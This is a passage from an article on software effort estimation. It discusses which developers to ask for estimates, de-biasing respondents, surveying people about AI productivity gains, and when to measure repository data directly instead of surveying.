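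The link between explicit methods and learning is only suggestive because the evidence comes from so few people. A team could still easily keep a table like the one above and require each new range to be consistent with it, which would make misses harder to explain away. *Evidence-based guidelines for assessment of software development cost uncertainty* (Jorgensen, 2005) has a similar first guideline, which is not to rely solely on unaided intuition.

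### Whom to ask

It is hard to identify the most skilled developers to ask for estimates. In *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl studied 104 professionals at two companies. The developers rated their own skill, estimated four larger and five smaller tasks, and then completed the smaller ones as a test.

| Indicator | Rank correlation with measured skill | How often it identified the better of two developers |
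|---|---|---|
| Company grade (junior, intermediate, senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
| Years as a developer | 0.28 | 60% |
| Self-rated skill in Java | 0.27 | 64% |
| Confidence in knowing how to solve the tasks | 0.37 | 64% |

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time, so none of these is much use for choosing between two people. About a quarter of the senior developers were in the least skilled quarter of the whole group.

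Low estimates don't reliably indicate skill either. For the larger tasks, the least skilled quarter estimated 43 hours on average, compared with 66 for the most skilled. For the smaller tasks, the least skilled gave the higher estimate, at 278 minutes compared with 112. Everyone tended to overestimate the smaller tasks, but the least skilled did so by more.

The least skilled developers estimated that the larger tasks would take about 9 times as long as the smaller ones, while the most skilled estimated about 35 times as long. This looks like regressive estimation, as the less skilled developers seem not to have seen how much the tasks differed. A manager who chooses the lowest bid for a large task may well hire a developer who hasn't understood it.

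Nobody in the study completed the larger tasks, so the researchers could judge those estimates only against other developers' times or estimates. Two of the three authors have a financial interest in the company that owns the skill test. The study doesn't show that skilled programmers are good at every kind of estimate. If anyone has kept past estimates of similar work, those are a more direct guide to whom to ask for an estimate.

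METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers about how much AI helps, instead of the people who do the work. It expects more grounded and less biased answers from these groups because they are closer to decisions about spending on AI tools, but it hasn't tested this.

Evidence from effort estimation is mixed on whether less involved people give better estimates. In one study, developers were strongly overconfident about their own tasks even when they could see their past accuracy, while other developers with the same information were much more realistic. This supports asking someone less involved, provided they have the records. But none of the five project managers who estimated the 2,400-hour project gave a range that contained the actual effort, and their ranges were the narrowest of any role. Managers also can't see how long the work would have taken without AI. Productivity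 researchers may have experimental data on this, but then it would be better to use the data directly.

### Telling people about a known gap

Researchers could also tell respondents how wrong earlier answers were. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* reports the closest test with developers, a two-to-three-hour workshop that reduced the influence of anchors (irrelevant numbers that sway estimates). Developers gave their estimates immediately afterward, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. The researchers did not assign developers to the workshop at random. They also had no record of anyone's true productivity, so they couldn't show that the estimates were more accurate.

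It is also unknown whether the lower answers from METR's staff, who knew about its 2025 trial, were more accurate. Researchers could test whether such knowledge helps by telling a random half of a trial's participants about the earlier gap and comparing both groups' estimates with the measured effect.

A known gap between estimates and results may also be out of date or specific to one kind of work. Someone who lowered their estimate of the gain because of METR's trial would have made it less accurate in the GitHub Copilot trial, where programmers already underestimated the gain.

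### When to skip the survey

If a repository already contains the target quantity, researchers should measure it. A short script can calculate the median commit size more accurately than any of these methods can estimate it. Asking developers for that figure is useful only for studying their beliefs.

Surveys and interviews are more useful for information that records lack, such as why a developer chose a particular design, whether anyone still needs an old feature, or what might go wrong in the next release. Forecasts need both kinds of information. As Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken point out, statistical models can't easily use detailed knowledge about the people on a project, while people tend to neglect the record of past errors.

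A manager could therefore tell developers how long similar tasks took, then ask whether this one is different. They might say, "Our last 20 database migrations took a median of 12 hours. Is there any reason to expect this one to take longer or shorter?" The 12-hour figure will probably anchor the answer, which helps if the earlier migrations were similar to this one.
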